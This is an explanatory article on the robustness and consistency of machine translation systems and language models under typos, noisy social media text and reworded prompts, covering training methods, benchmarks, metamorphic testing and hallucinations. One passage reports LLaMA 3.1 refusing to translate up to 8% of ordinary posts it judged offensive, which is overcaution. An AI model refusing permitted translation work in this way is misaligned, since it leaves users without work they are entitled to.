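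Adversarial stability training combines both approaches. Its training loss has three equally weighted terms. The first two are the translation losses on the clean sentence and on an altered version, with the same reference for both. The third comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to detect from the encoder's internal values whether the sentence was altered, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

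On Chinese–English validation data, BLEU was 41.38 with ordinary training, 42.93 with the altered sentences added, and 43.57 with the discriminator as well. The altered sentences therefore raised BLEU by more than twice as much as the discriminator did. Training was less steady, with BLEU falling by up to 7 points before it recovered.

Cheng and colleagues altered the training sentences by either replacing a fifth of the words or adding small random numbers to every word's embedding. To test the models, they changed up to five words per sentence. The percentages in the table, calculated from their scores, are the share of clean BLEU that remained after five changes.

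| Training | Clean BLEU | Words swapped | Words replaced | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 | 80% | 51% | 69% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 44.44 | 81% | 55% | 70% |
| Replaced words | 43.57 | 83% | 70% | 73% |

The model trained with noise in its embeddings translated clean text best, but swaps and deletions lowered its score by almost as large a percentage as they lowered the ordinary model's. It translated altered sentences better than the ordinary model mainly because its translations were better overall.

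The model trained on replaced words clearly outperforms the others only when tested on replaced words, and that test is hard to interpret. The program put random words into the sentence but kept the original reference, so a model could score higher by ignoring the new words. The training replacements were meant to be similar in meaning to the original words, but the formula in the paper makes even a perfect match only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an unrelated word. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands, nearly all the replacements would be unrelated. If the program followed the formula, the model was trained on the same kind of random replacement it was later tested on.

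For the trained model, Cheng and colleagues report BLEU against references but do not repeat the introduction's comparison between outputs. They report that the discriminator did no better than chance by the end of training, and conclude that the encoder behaved nearly consistently. However, the discriminator classifies one sentence at a time, so its failure shows only that altered sentences as a group look like clean ones. A particular sentence and its altered version could still have quite different internal values.

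### Separating agreement from translation

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Machine Translation with Consistency-Aware Meta-Learning*, focus on correct rewordings rather than errors. They produce these rewordings by replacing a fifth of the words with similar ones, then translating the sentence into the target language and back with some random noise. They acknowledge that many of the results are only roughly equivalent to the original.

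One of their two penalty terms compares the predictions from both versions, as in the combined loss above, but treats the predictions from one version as fixed. Training can then move only the other version's predictions towards the fixed ones, which makes it harder for the model to reach agreement by making a good prediction worse. For the other term, the model fills in hidden words in one version after reading the other.

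In each training step, the software first makes a trial update that rewards only agreement. It then computes the translation loss plus the agreement terms at half weight, and makes the real update. This follows a technique called meta-learning, in which a model learns in one stage what it will need in the next.

For English–German, the ordinary model scored 27.53 BLEU. Adding the artificial rewordings to the training data gave 27.87, adding the penalties in the normal way gave 28.01, and the two-part procedure gave 28.64. Without the penalty on predictions, the two-part procedure gave 28.12. The penalties therefore helped little beyond the added data until the researchers changed the training procedure.

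Despite the method's name, Weng and colleagues don't score consistency. Their closest test uses 300 Chinese sentences, for which two professional translators wrote alternative versions based on different English references. As the researchers replaced more of one translator's sentences with the other's, BLEU fell for all models but less for theirs, which shows a smaller loss of quality on reworded text. They also count how many translations fall into each range of BLEU scores and describe the result as more stable. But fewer low-scoring translations only show that a model is better on this test, and its output could still change with every rewording.

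### Choosing harmful alterations

Random changes are often harmless, so a model may learn little from them. Adversarial training looks for changes that do the most damage. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes a method that uses the gradient, which shows how the translation loss would respond to a small change in a word's embedding $e_i$. As Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant explain it, the program picks 15% of the source pieces at random and replaces each with

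$$\hat{x}_i = \arg\max_{x \in V_i} \cos\big(e(x) - e_i,\; \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

$V_i$ contains the replacements that a language model considers most likely at that position, and $e(x)$ is the embedding of a candidate. The program chooses the candidate closest to the direction in which the loss increases. It also alters the target words that the decoder reads. A likely replacement can still have the wrong meaning, since "coffee" fits most sentences in which "tea" does. *AdvAug* (2020) reports that the resulting sentences are unnatural, and trains on mixtures of embeddings instead of words.

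In masked adversarial generation, Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant train a small language model to choose the replacement words. It scores higher for likely words and for words that the translation model then translates badly. The translation model trains on the original and altered sentences at the same time. Because the small model reads the source and its translation together, it may be able to detect when a replacement no longer fits the translation. Training takes 1.5 times as long as usual, compared with 3.5 times for their version of the gradient method. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant couldn't reproduce that method's published results, even after contacting one of its creators.

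They also measured consistency. The table shows their English–German results with a vocabulary of 32,000 subwords. The last four columns are CONSIS scores after they added an unknown character at the start or end of the sentence, replaced one word in ten, or changed letters.

| Training | BLEU | Start | End | Words | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 46.7 | 28.3 |
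| Ordinary, double batch | 26.7 | 62.4 | 72.8 | 45.9 | 27.4 |
| Random replacements | 26.4 | 66.2 | 83.8 | 49.4 | 29.6 |
| Language model, likely words only | 26.9 | 64.8 | 86.8 | 47.7 | 28.7 |
| Language model, likely and harmful words | 26.8 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 52.1 | 31.4 |

Adding an altered copy of every sentence doubles the text the model processes at each training step, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on a doubled batch. Doubling the batch alone raised BLEU by 0.6 and lowered consistency on all four tests.

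Compared with this baseline, training on harmful replacements raised BLEU by only 0.1 but consistency by between 4 and 8 points, so the method would have looked useless if judged by BLEU alone. Quality on altered text also improved. Replacing words lowered per-sentence chrF by 8.2 points for the double-batch model and 7.1 for the adversarially trained one. On a separate test set with many naturally noisy sentences, the adversarially trained model scored 19.8 BLEU, compared with 19.1.

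On the test that put the unknown character at the end, random replacements gave higher consistency than adversarial ones, and likely words chosen without the adversarial goal gave the highest. With a vocabulary of 40,000 subwords, the score for likely words fell from 86.8 to 78.2, slightly below the adversarial method's 79.6, while random replacements still scored higher, at 84.6. A difference of several points on this test may therefore depend as much on how the tokenizer splits the text as on the training method.

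## Large multilingual models and language models

Adversarial training and random word splits come from work on small models, most of which translate a single language pair. Much larger models can withstand typos better without these techniques. Peters and Martins compared four kinds of system and report that the developers of the large open ones used no technique specifically meant to make them robust.

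| System | Parameters | Languages | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 to 235 million | one pair per model | encoder and decoder |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 202 | encoder and decoder |
| Tower (TowerInstruct) | 7 billion | 10 | language model |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | not public | language model |

The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection with professional translations into about 200 languages. The systems translated from English into German, French, Korean and Portuguese, and back. Peters and Martins altered between 10% and 100% of the words in the source, one kind of error at a time. They swapped two neighbouring letters, dropped a letter, doubled one, or replaced one with its neighbour on that language's usual keyboard. For Korean, they first broke written syllables into the separate letters that people type.

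To describe each system's results with one number, they fitted a straight line to its losses. If $p$ is the share of altered words and $\Delta(p)$ is the change in COMET from the clean text, the line must pass through zero, because no noise means no loss. The usual least-squares slope is then

$$\text{COMET-slope} = \frac{\sum_p p\,\Delta(p)}{\sum_p p^2}$$

It estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word contained an error. Each cell in the table lists the values for OPUS, NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5, in that order.

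| Error | English–German | German–English | Korean–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | −73.6 / −22.5 / −19.4 / −3.9 | −65.8 / −18.2 / −28.5 / −4.4 | −50.0 / −22.9 / −26.2 / −20.9 |
| Letter dropped | −69.4 / −22.1 / −18.4 / −6.6 | −54.2 / −16.5 / −19.3 / −6.6 | −44.1 / −20.8 / −24.6 / −17.8 |
| Letter doubled | −56.4 / −3.7 / −3.2 / −1.1 | −35.2 / −4.0 / −4.1 / −1.4 | −31.1 / −4.2 / −7.7 / −5.6 |
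| Wrong key | −74.1 / −26.2 / −28.6 / −8.2 | −64.5 / −20.2 / −29.5 / −9.2 | −38.5 / −26.4 / −23.8 / −16.3 |

On clean English–German text, the four systems scored within 4 points of each other (84.6 for OPUS and 88.5 for GPT-3.5). With letters swapped, their slopes ranged from −73.6 to −3.9. According to the fitted line, GPT-3.5 translates English with letters swapped in every word about as well as OPUS translates correct English. French–English is an even clearer case. All four systems scored between 89.2 and 89.6 on clean text, too close to indicate that their slopes for swapped letters would range from −66.0 to −5.9.

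The slope mostly reflects losses under heavy noise. With ten evenly spaced levels from 10% to 100%, the levels of 50% and above have 92% of the weight in the formula. A hypothetical model whose loss grows with the square of the noise, from 0.4 points at 10% to 40 points at 100%, would have a slope of −31. That slope implies a loss of about 3 points at 10% noise, nearly eight times the true figure. If the real losses are roughly proportional to the noise, then at one misspelling in ten words, the rate Niu and colleagues used, OPUS loses about 7 COMET points in English–German, NLLB and Tower lose about 2, and GPT-3.5 loses less than half a point.

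Large models can also turn noisy input into fluent but wrong English, which a reader who doesn't know the source language would have little reason to suspect. Peters and Martins measured the fluency of French-to-English translations by how predictable they were to GPT-2, an older language model. As they swapped letters in more of the French words, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English. But NLLB lost about 21 COMET points at the highest noise level, so many of its fluent translations must have been wrong or incomplete.

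### Size, number of languages and tokenizers

The smallest of the three robust systems has 14 times as many parameters as the largest OPUS model, and all three are multilingual, so either property could explain their robustness. Peters and Martins tested this on English–French by adding three more multilingual models. Swapped letters harmed M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters nearly as much as OPUS. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters, almost the same size, behaved much like the 3.3-billion version. A 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, distilled from a far larger one, fell between the two.

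Neither size nor multilingual training is therefore enough. The number of languages doesn't seem to be decisive either, since the slopes for Tower and NLLB are often close even though Tower covers 10 languages and NLLB covers 202. The training text is an obvious remaining candidate, because a model can learn what "teh" means if it appears often in training. Peters and Martins don't test this and leave the cause open.

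They also looked at the tokenizers. One wrong keystroke in every English word raised the number of pieces per word by 57% for NLLB and 74% for Tower (calculated from the published averages), slightly more for GPT-3.5, and by far the most for OPUS. The extra pieces make the input harder for the model to process and slow it down. OPUS had both the largest increase and the worst losses in translation quality, which is consistent with the tokenizer causing the losses. But GPT-3.5 had a larger increase than NLLB and lost only a third as many COMET points in English–French (8.2 compared with 25.1).

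Korean gives another reason to doubt that stable tokenization explains robustness to typos. Tower splits Korean into small pieces, and typos leave more of them unchanged than they do of NLLB's. Yet Tower lost more quality than NLLB when letters were swapped, dropped or doubled, and lost less only when a wrong key was typed. GPT-3.5 also splits Korean into small pieces, but Korean was by far its weakest source language. It lost 20.9 points when Korean letters were swapped, compared with 4 to 7 points for German, French or Portuguese. Stable pieces may help a little, but the model's familiarity with misspelled words in the language probably matters more.

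### Were the large models more consistent?

COMET-slope measures quality loss, so these tests don't show whether the large models' translations changed less. In writing on language models, it is easy to miss this difference when both properties are called "robust". *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as maintaining performance, consistency and reliability together. Its formula has a separate term for consistency, but as printed, that term compares the errors of the two outputs instead of the outputs themselves, so two completely different translations with equally large errors would count as perfectly consistent.

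Peters and Martins did compare outputs in one experiment, which used social media posts from MultiLexNorm. This collection pairs posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people rewrote in standard spelling, but it has no translations. The experiment used 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish posts, in which 7% to 9% of the words were non-standard. Each system translated both versions of every post.

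They scored the results in three ways. "Faux-BLEU" treats the translation of the clean post as the reference for the translation of the noisy one, so it measures consistency, but in only one direction. It also counts subwords instead of words, so its values aren't comparable with CONSIS scores. "Faux-COMET" does the same with COMET. To estimate the loss of quality, they used COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that judges a translation from the source alone. They scored both translations against the clean source and subtracted the noisy translation's score from the clean one's. The systems rank in the same order as before.

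| Direction | Consistency (faux-BLEU) | Estimated loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 82.1 / 86.1 / 87.3 / 87.1 | 6.54 / 2.73 / 1.74 / 1.15 |
| German–English | 75.4 / 75.8 / 74.6 / 83.1 | 4.04 / 2.70 / 2.18 / 1.32 |
| English–Spanish | 85.4 / 88.2 / 87.9 / 89.1 | 4.51 / 2.16 / 1.50 / 0.72 |
| Spanish–English | 86.2 / 88.0 / 85.5 / 87.9 | 2.80 / 2.39 / 1.98 / 0.91 |

GPT-3.5 had the smallest estimated loss of quality in all four directions, followed by Tower, NLLB and OPUS. Consistency doesn't follow that order. From German into English, Tower lost about half as much quality as OPUS, but its translations changed slightly more. The same happened from Spanish. With just over 500 posts per language, differences of less than a point could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that Tower was no more consistent than OPUS in these two directions. GPT-3.5 was more consistent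 than OPUS in every direction, by between 2 and 8 points.

Tower scored higher than OPUS in all four translation directions on faux-COMET, which is less sensitive to wording. Peters and Martins conclude that NLLB tends to preserve the wording of its translation, while Tower tends to preserve the meaning. Alternatively, Tower may have carried over more of the posts' casual tone, which faux-BLEU would count as inconsistency.

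The large systems also translated the Reddit comments in MTNT better than OPUS. GPT-3.5 scored 84.7 on COMET when translating from French, and OPUS scored 80.1. Their scores had differed by only 0.2 points on clean FLORES text. Unfamiliar slang and topics could also explain the wider gap, since few words in the comments are misspelled. Further training on Reddit comments raised the scores of OPUS and NLLB by 1.6 to 1.9 points. With this training, NLLB matched Tower in English–French, though Tower had no such training.

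### Correcting the source first

Correcting spelling before translation is an alternative to making the translation model robust. If a corrector restored the original sentence exactly, a deterministic translation system would produce the original translation, and consistency would be perfect. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English: JamSpell, a fast conventional spell checker that looks at runs of three words, and mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that was further trained on misspelled text.

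When every word had two letters swapped, the chrF score between the noisy and the original text was 40. Correcting the spelling with JamSpell raised it to 76, and with mT5 to 86. When at least half of the words were misspelled, correction with mT5 improved the English–French OPUS model by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse, presumably because it was already better than the correctors at recovering the intended words. Running the correctors on clean text lowered COMET scores only slightly, by at most 0.5 points with JamSpell and 0.11 with mT5.

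On Reddit comments, both correctors lowered the score of every system by more than a point. For Tower, mT5 improved the translation of 29% of the comments and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%. Using the reference to pick the best of the three translations of each comment would have added about one point. Peters and Martins take this to suggest that better correctors could be useful, but some of that gain is automatic, because the best of any three differing translations will score higher on average than a single one.

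### Newer models and more realistic typos

Peters and Martins published the study at a conference in July 2025, but the version of GPT-3.5 they tested dates from November 2023. Zhao and colleagues, who built MulTypo, a program that generates typos based on keyboard layout, tested newer models. They used Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and concluded that typos harm small and large models alike. This appears to contradict the finding that large models have become robust.

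Much of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Zhao and colleagues report the effect of size as an average over five tasks, only one of which is translation, so their percentages don't measure translation alone. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. For OLMo, the losses were 9.5% and 4.3%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. The average includes school mathematics, where one misread word can ruin a solution. Qwen's accuracy on that task fell from about 40% on clean text to 27% at the highest noise level.

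For translation alone, they give exact scores for one model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, on English, German, French and Hindi. The columns show the number of typos per 100 words.

| Source of the typos | 10 | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| The same four errors, ignoring the keyboard | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Real edits from Wikipedia | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |

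Between the lightest and the heaviest noise, the score fell by 16% with MulTypo, 32% with the cruder typos and 36% with the Wikipedia edits. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of different meaning, so even a correct translation of the edited text would lose points. At 10 typos per 100 words, the three kinds of noise give nearly equal scores, and the realism of the typos makes a visible difference only when there are more typos than most people make.

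Zhao and colleagues don't name the metric behind these scores. Values around 35 look more like BLEU than COMET, and BLEU also falls when a typo changes only the wording of the translation. Tower's fitted line implies that its COMET score for English–German with swapped letters would drop by about 14% over the same range of noise. That is close to MulTypo's 16%, but percentage drops in different metrics aren't directly comparable.

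MulTypo's noise is also milder than its typo rates suggest. The program never changes the first letter of a word, leaves numbers alone, and can put two typos into one word, so 70 typos per 100 words damage fewer than 70 words. However, the model also had to handle typos in the source sentences of the three example translations in its prompt.

The two studies are compatible. Peters and Martins show that large models lose far less than small dedicated ones, but their figures for NLLB and Tower still include losses of around 20 points at full noise. Zhao and colleagues show that language models of up to 13 billion parameters still lose something, but they don't compare them with an older translation model. The largest commercial models of 2026 are probably at least as robust as GPT-3.5 was, but neither study covers them.

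Both studies found differences between translating from English and into it. Zhao and colleagues report that all three model families were more robust to typos in English than in other languages, especially languages such as Armenian and Georgian. Tower shows the same pattern with swapped letters, losing 17 to 19 points when translating from English and 26 to 29 when translating into it. NLLB shows hardly any difference between the two directions, and OPUS lost more when translating from English. That suggests the advantage comes from the large amount of English, typos included, in language models' training data. But Zhao and colleagues limited each translation to 100 subwords. If that cut off long translations into Georgian or Armenian, those would have scored badly with or without typos, and translation from English would look more robust than it is.

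### Different translations on repeated runs

A test of how typos affect a language model's output needs a baseline of repeated runs on the same input, even at temperature 0. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, describes how a tiny numerical difference early in the output can change everything after it. The study also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting on Amazon's cloud service. Testers can't request the most likely output from such a model, so they have to rely on the baseline.

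Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on eight common tasks. The outputs varied, even though the settings should have produced the same output each time. They propose the total agreement rate, the share of inputs for which all runs produce exactly the same text. This rate depends heavily on the number of runs. If each run has an independent 5% chance of departing from the usual output, all runs will give the usual output 90% of the time with two runs, but only 60% with ten.

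Few measurements exist for translation, and some of them concern quality instead of wording. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models' grammar and translation, compared temperature 0 with the default setting on 600 translations per model. The average scores differed by 0.003 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 and by 0.033 for Grok 4.3. *M-GATE* counts all three differences as negligible, although the margin of error for Grok 4.3 excludes zero. These averages don't show how many translations changed. Wang and colleagues measured wording and found clear differences between repeated translations.

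### The wording of the prompt

A language model also needs an instruction, and users can phrase it in many ways or misspell it. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) left the source sentences intact and added errors to four prompts that teams had used in the 2024 WMT contest. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then translated 500 passages each from Czech into Ukrainian, German into English and English into Chinese.

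The choice of prompt affected quality more than most realistic errors did, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Misspellings did more harm than clumsy phrasing. The correlation between translation quality and a prompt's similarity to its correct form was 0.49 for realistic misspellings and 0.18 for the simple phrases of a beginner. This correlation shows how regularly quality fell as the errors increased, not how far it fell. One of the four prompts worked better in beginner's English.

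Schmidtová and colleagues read samples of the output and found that most models' translations stayed fairly stable. The scores fell mainly because the models added text, such as "here is your translation", a copy of the source or a comment on the misspelled prompt. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, added little, but its translations varied more, and a lower score more often meant a worse translation. The models could also translate with prompts that no person could read, as long as the language names and the source sentence were intact.

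If a model writes "Here is the translation:" before one output but not the other, BLEU between the two will drop even if the translations are identical. A tester measuring consistency should strip such phrases first and check that each output is in the requested language. More errors in the prompt led all six models to answer in the wrong language more often, and COMET may still give a high score to a Russian translation when the prompt asked for Ukrainian.

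A model's output can be stable across prompts simply because the model does not follow the instructions in them. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) translated social media posts with and without detailed instructions about slang, emojis and swearing. They computed BLEU between the outputs for different prompts and found little variation in Tower's wording. Its quality scores also changed little, with gains of at most 0.6 COMET points. This stability suits users who want predictable output, but a customer who asks Tower to keep the hashtags or the tone may not get what they asked for.

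### Correcting, censoring and refusing

Whether a language model should tidy up a post depends on what the user wants. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the translation instructions for four collections of posts. All four required translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differed on most other points. For RoCS-MT, people first rewrote the English posts in standard spelling, and translators worked from that version. Each noisy post therefore shares a reference translation with its clean version, and a model is right to translate both the same way. For PFSMB, translators kept abbreviations and drawn-out words, turning the French *ouiii* into "yesss", so a post and its tidied version should have different translations.

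Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, translated much as the RoCS-MT instructions require even when they were not in the prompt. It corrected spelling, grammar and missing capitals, and adding the instructions raised its COMET score by only 0.2. It also softened swear words and dropped user names from the beginning of posts. On one collection, where many posts begin with lists of names, instructions on how to treat the names added about 9 COMET points.

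Instructions didn't help when Gemma 2 failed to recognise a word. One French post contains *stoplé*, a phonetic spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"), in a plea to someone called Thomas to leave Nabila. The model produced "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila" both with and without the instructions, so its translation was consistent but wrong.

Language models can also respond to the source instead of translating it. If the text is a question, the model may answer it. Schmidtová and colleagues also saw models ask for clarification when the prompt was illegible, but they don't count how often. Neither they nor Nishimwe and colleagues report how many source sentences a model answered instead of translating.

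LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, refused to translate up to 3% of the posts in a collection, usually because it classified them as offensive, though very short or incomplete posts also caused failures. When instructed to preserve swearing, it refused up to 8%. A refusal lowers the quality score, but if the model refuses both the original and the misspelled post in the same words, the pair will get a perfect score on a consistency test.

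## Finding translation errors without a reference

A consistency test can't detect when a language model answers different inputs with the same refusal, but a tester could catch this by submitting two unrelated posts and checking that the outputs differ. Both tests are forms of *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester specifies how the outputs for related inputs should compare and flags every case that breaks this rule. Neither needs a reference translation, so both can run on any text in the source language.

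*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides metamorphic testing into four steps. The tester picks an input, transforms it into one or more follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them, and checks whether the expected relation holds. The survey defines this relation as a necessary property of a correct system, so a violation reveals a fault even when nobody knows the right output. This is exactly true in arithmetic, where a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 3 and −3. If it doesn't, at least one result is wrong.

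Two translations can both be correct even if they break the relation. A relation that suits one task may also be wrong for another. To test software that labels text as positive or negative, the survey suggests replacing "good" with "excellent" in "The movie is good" and expecting the same label. A translation system, however, should translate the two sentences differently.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) found 44 papers that define such relations for language tasks, all from 2018 or later. The papers contain 191 relations, including 24 for translation. Only two of the 24 require the translation to differ, while the others require some part or property of it to stay the same.

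### When the structure should stay the same

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) starts from the idea that similar sentences should have translations with similar grammatical structures. Its program makes several copies of a sentence and replaces one word in each, keeping the grammar intact. The translation system translates the original and the copies, and the program compares the structure of each copy's translation with that of the original's translation. The program then reports the translations that differ most, if any look suspicious.

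This test should catch one of the errors Fadaee and Monz reported, in which changing 43 to 45 turned a coach carrying senior citizens into "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". It would probably also flag the two German translations of the sentence about Mr Ivanov's new post, because one has *hat … übernommen* and the other *nahm … auf*. The change of tense is harmless, but anyone who reads the pair will notice a real error in both, which translate "post" as *Beitrag*. The program includes the original sentence and its translation in every report so that readers can spot errors like this.

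The test misses a wrong noun if the rest of the sentence keeps its structure. It also misses a structural mistake that occurs in every copy.

*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He and Meister, 2020) presents another tool, Purity, which checks whether a phrase keeps its translation when it appears in different contexts. The errors it found include missing words, superfluous words, mistranslated phrases and modifiers attached to the wrong word. It could also raise a false alarm about "these dates", because Dutch translates the phrase differently for fruit and for days.

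TransRepair replaces a word with one that occurs in similar contexts, then tries to fix the errors it finds. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it uses the translations of the altered sentences to improve the original translation. This method could have helped with Fadaee and Monz's sentence about being relieved, but the program would have had to pick the one correct translation out of four.

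*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes several further approaches. Constituency-invariant testing checks whether a sentence's structure resembles that of a sentence derived from it. Another tool, *SemMT* (2020), checks whether translation preserves the meaning of logical relations and quantities, which might help find dropped negations.

### When the translation should change

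PatInv, a tool by Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), looks for *pathological invariance*, where sentences with different meanings have the same translation. In the catalogue by Cho and colleagues, the two translation relations that require the translation to change fit this idea. One replaces words with random ones, and the other removes words.

Suppose a model translates both "The bank raised its fees" and "The bank lowered its fees" as *Die Bank erhöhte ihre Gebühren*. The outputs are identical, so they get a perfect consistency score and pass a test of structure. PatInv would flag them, because *erhöhte* means "raised" and the translation can't be right for both sentences. It would also catch a program that prints the same sentence for every input.

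An identical translation can still be correct if the target language doesn't express the difference. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" both become *Hän on lääkäri* in Finnish, which uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". An identical translation may also be correct because the random replacement is a synonym. The test can also miss an error, such as when a model still translates "lowered" as "raised" but changes an unrelated word, so the two translations differ.

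Cho and colleagues collected the false-alarm rates from earlier studies. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest rates from one study's experiments.

| Method | What should happen | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | One word changes, the structure stays | 22–30% |
| PatInv | The meaning changes, so does the translation | 23–57% |
| Purity | A phrase keeps its translation in a new context | 0–22% |
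| TransRepair | One word changes, the rest stays | 9–23% |
| Constituency-invariant testing | Related sentences keep a similar structure | 13–37% |
| Syntactic tree pruning | A shortened sentence keeps a matching structure | 16–38% |

For structure-invariant testing, 70% to 78% of the alarms pointed to real errors. PatInv's worst result was 43%, but it looks for errors that most of the other methods would count as successes. The studies differ in their settings and test sentences, so small gaps between the methods mean little. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't show how many errors a method misses, since a tool that raised a single, correct alarm in a million sentences would have a perfect rate.

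### Hallucinations after a small change

A more extreme test looks for translations that collapse after a small change to the source. With $y$ for the reference, $y'$ for the original translation and $y'_\delta$ for the translation of the altered sentence, a common rule is

$$\text{BLEU}(y', y) > a \quad \text{and} \quad \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta, y') < b$$

The first condition requires a reasonable original translation, and the second requires the new one to have almost nothing in common with it. Raunak and colleagues use an adjusted form of BLEU with thresholds equivalent to 9 and 1 out of 100. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses 30 and 3, and excludes outputs that mostly copy the altered source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues,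 2022) uses a drop from above 20 to below 3, but its test inserts an unknown token into the part of the translation that the model has already written, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typo.

The first condition requires a reference, so the full rule only works on test sets that have one. Someone without references can apply the second condition alone, but will also flag cases where the original translation was the bad one. The second threshold is low enough to exclude most harmless rewordings, at least in longer sentences. It also excludes most errors, since a translation that is missing only the word "not" still has a BLEU score far above 3.

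In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, when a few letters were missing from an English passage about the group Republicans Abroad, the model produced a Chinese sentence about website administrators who may keep or delete comments. The model may have learned that sentence from a notice on a web page. Starting from 50,000 sentence pairs in the training data, the researchers found 1,307 hallucinations after inserting a word or punctuation mark at the beginning, 623 after misspelling words and 270 after capitalising them.

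Raunak and colleagues looked for the sentences that are most vulnerable to this. They trained ten German–English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each sentence, they measured how much higher the average chrF score was for models that had trained on it than for models that hadn't. A large difference suggests that a model can translate the sentence well only by memorising it. One heavily memorised pair was *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

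They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and in front of 100 random ones. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the random sentences. The 3,000 altered versions of memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations. When the researchers used BLEU to measure memorisation, the counts were 42 memorised sentences and 2 random ones. When they used exact matches, the counts were 8 and 4, which is much weaker evidence.

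A good translation of a memorised sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model can translate similar ones. But the comparison involves the extreme end of the training data, so we can infer little from the high rate about ordinary new text.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* found far fewer such failures. The researchers translated from English into 31 languages with four models of the M2M family (including the distilled SMaLL-100) and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They altered the English sentences by misspelling words, inserting common words at the beginning, or changing capital letters. For the languages with the most training data, only SMaLL-100 hallucinated, at a rate of 0.02%.

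ChatGPT failed more often in languages with a moderate amount of data (0.18%) than in those with little (0.06%). In many of its failures, it wrote in the wrong language, ran on too long, or replied that a translation was impossible. Most of the failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another output, so the small change to the source may not have been the only cause.

The researchers also found almost no correlation between the quality of the original translation and these failures, so a tester can't save much work by checking only the weaker translations.

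### Hallucinations on unaltered text

A model can also hallucinate when nobody has altered the source. Researchers call these errors *natural hallucinations*, and a test that compares outputs can miss them completely. Raunak and colleagues trained a model on deliberately mismatched data and gave it a German sentence saying that only intensive inspections can reveal a problem. The model translated it as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in the same style.

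The multilingual study measured both kinds of hallucination. The table gives the average rates for languages with little training data.

| Model | After a small change | On unaltered text |
|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 0.21% | 2.4% |
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 0.26% | 15.2% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.08% | 12.5% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion parameters | 0.30% | 11.2% |

The columns cover different sentences and languages, so they don't show that altering a sentence makes it safer. For the first column, the researchers took the sentences that all five models had translated acceptably and kept only the top fifth by average score. This filter removes the sentences on which a model hallucinates even without any alteration. The second column includes translation in both directions, and a few languages with very bad results raise its averages. The medians range from 0.6% to 2.9%.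 Even so, a tester who looked only at the first column would think these models far more reliable than they are.

Some natural hallucinations are easy to detect without a reference. A program can detect a model stuck repeating a phrase by counting four-word sequences. The researchers flagged a translation when its most frequent sequence occurred at least two more times than the source's most frequent sequence. Fluent hallucinations are harder to find, but some recur for several unrelated source sentences, so PatInv's principle can help detect them. This matters most when the recurring text is offensive. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and models often repeated the same toxic text for different sources.

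Average quality scores can also hide the problem. Raunak and colleagues' German–English model scored 33.65 BLEU without mismatched training data, and models trained with four kinds of mismatch scored between 33.26 and 34.03. But on 21 sentences from a different source, one of the mismatched models got stuck repeating itself in 76% of its translations.

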